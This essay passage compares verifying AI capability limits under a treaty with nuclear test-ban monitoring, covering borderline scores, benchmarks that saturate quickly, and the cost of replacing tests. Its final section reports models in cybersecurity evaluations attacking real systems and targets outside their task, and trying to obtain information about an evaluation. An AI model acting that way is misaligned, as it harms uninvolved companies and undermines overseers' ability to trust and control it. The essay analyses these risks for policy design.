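### A capability is not an event

The test-ban treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, and an explosion either happened or it didn't. But AI capabilities come in degrees, and nearly every dangerous one has legitimate uses. A model that finds security flaws can help a company repair its software or help a criminal break into it. Similarly, Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same computers can train both medical models and cyberweapons.

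A limit on AI models' abilities would constantly produce borderline cases, which are rare under the test-ban treaty, though safety experiments are one example. If a treaty restricted models that solve more than half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model solved 52 out of 100, its true success rate on such tasks could easily be anywhere from 42% to 62%. Using more tasks would narrow the range, but a model at 51% would still be hardly more dangerous than one at 49%.

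States could avoid part of the problem by forbidding an act instead of a capability. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring developers to test certain models for risks from weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing them widely. Whether a developer skipped the test is a clear factual question, much like whether a bomb went off.

Somebody would still have to decide which results are acceptable. Baker and colleagues warn that even if inspectors can prove that a model scores below a limit, showing that the limit prevents the harm the treaty is meant to prevent takes separate work. Proof that an explosion was nuclear would almost settle whether somebody broke the test ban, but people would still have to work out what it means that a model scored 52%.

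### Tests that go out of date

Approval of NET-VISA took 16 years. The delay was inconvenient but not disastrous, because earthquakes and explosions still produced the same kinds of waves when it ended.

AI tests can become useless much faster than methods of monitoring for explosions. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had reached 98% by September 2026. Epoch soon declared the test saturated. Epoch had corrected the problems in between, but this explains very little of the rise, because the best model in 2025 gave at most three correct answers, which would be only 7% of the 43 problems in the new version.

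Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, compared with Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness. If AI tests typically lasted 14 months, about 14 would expire, one after another, in the time a body as slow as the IDC was with NET-VISA took to approve a new one.

A saturated test still shows that a model has passed a certain level, which may be all that a treaty limit requires. But it can't show how far above that level the model is, or which of two models that solve every task is more capable. The body would replace the tasks but keep some of its other work unchanged, such as signing transcripts and publishing corrections.

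Replacing AI tests with reliable new ones is slow and expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming test, were broken. Careful checking requires experts, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also note that the chemical weapons inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

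States would therefore have to let the body change tasks without negotiating each change. They would lose some of the protection they have in Vienna, where the criteria for screening events must be fixed in advance. A government could reasonably worry that inspectors had chosen new tasks to catch its developer's latest model.

### Tests that affect the outside world

A seismometer can't damage anything by recording an explosion, but an AI test gives a model goals and tools, and a capable model may use them in ways the testers didn't intend. In 2026, models taking cybersecurity tests acted on real computer systems outside the tests. Business Standard reports that in one incident, OpenAI's models became focused on solving an evaluation and tried to obtain information about it.

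OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation an early version of Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Since the two tests rank the models in opposite order, neither is a safe basis for predicting what a model will do in another test.

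Nuclear monitoring can also be active. Scientists set off calibration explosions, and inspectors may eventually drill into a suspected test site. But people plan those actions and choose where they happen. When a model under test attacks a real company, the testers may learn about it only afterwards, and the company may be in a country with no part in the test. An international body would need rules on who pays for the damage and who must be told.

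The obvious precaution is to cut the test off from the internet, which makes it safer but less realistic, so the model may more easily recognise that it is being tested. Inspectors may also need to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, which makes any escape more dangerous. A sensible compromise would be to run the riskiest tests in isolation and use less dangerous tasks for the realistic tests, but inspectors would then know least about how a model behaves when it has both dangerous abilities and real internet access.
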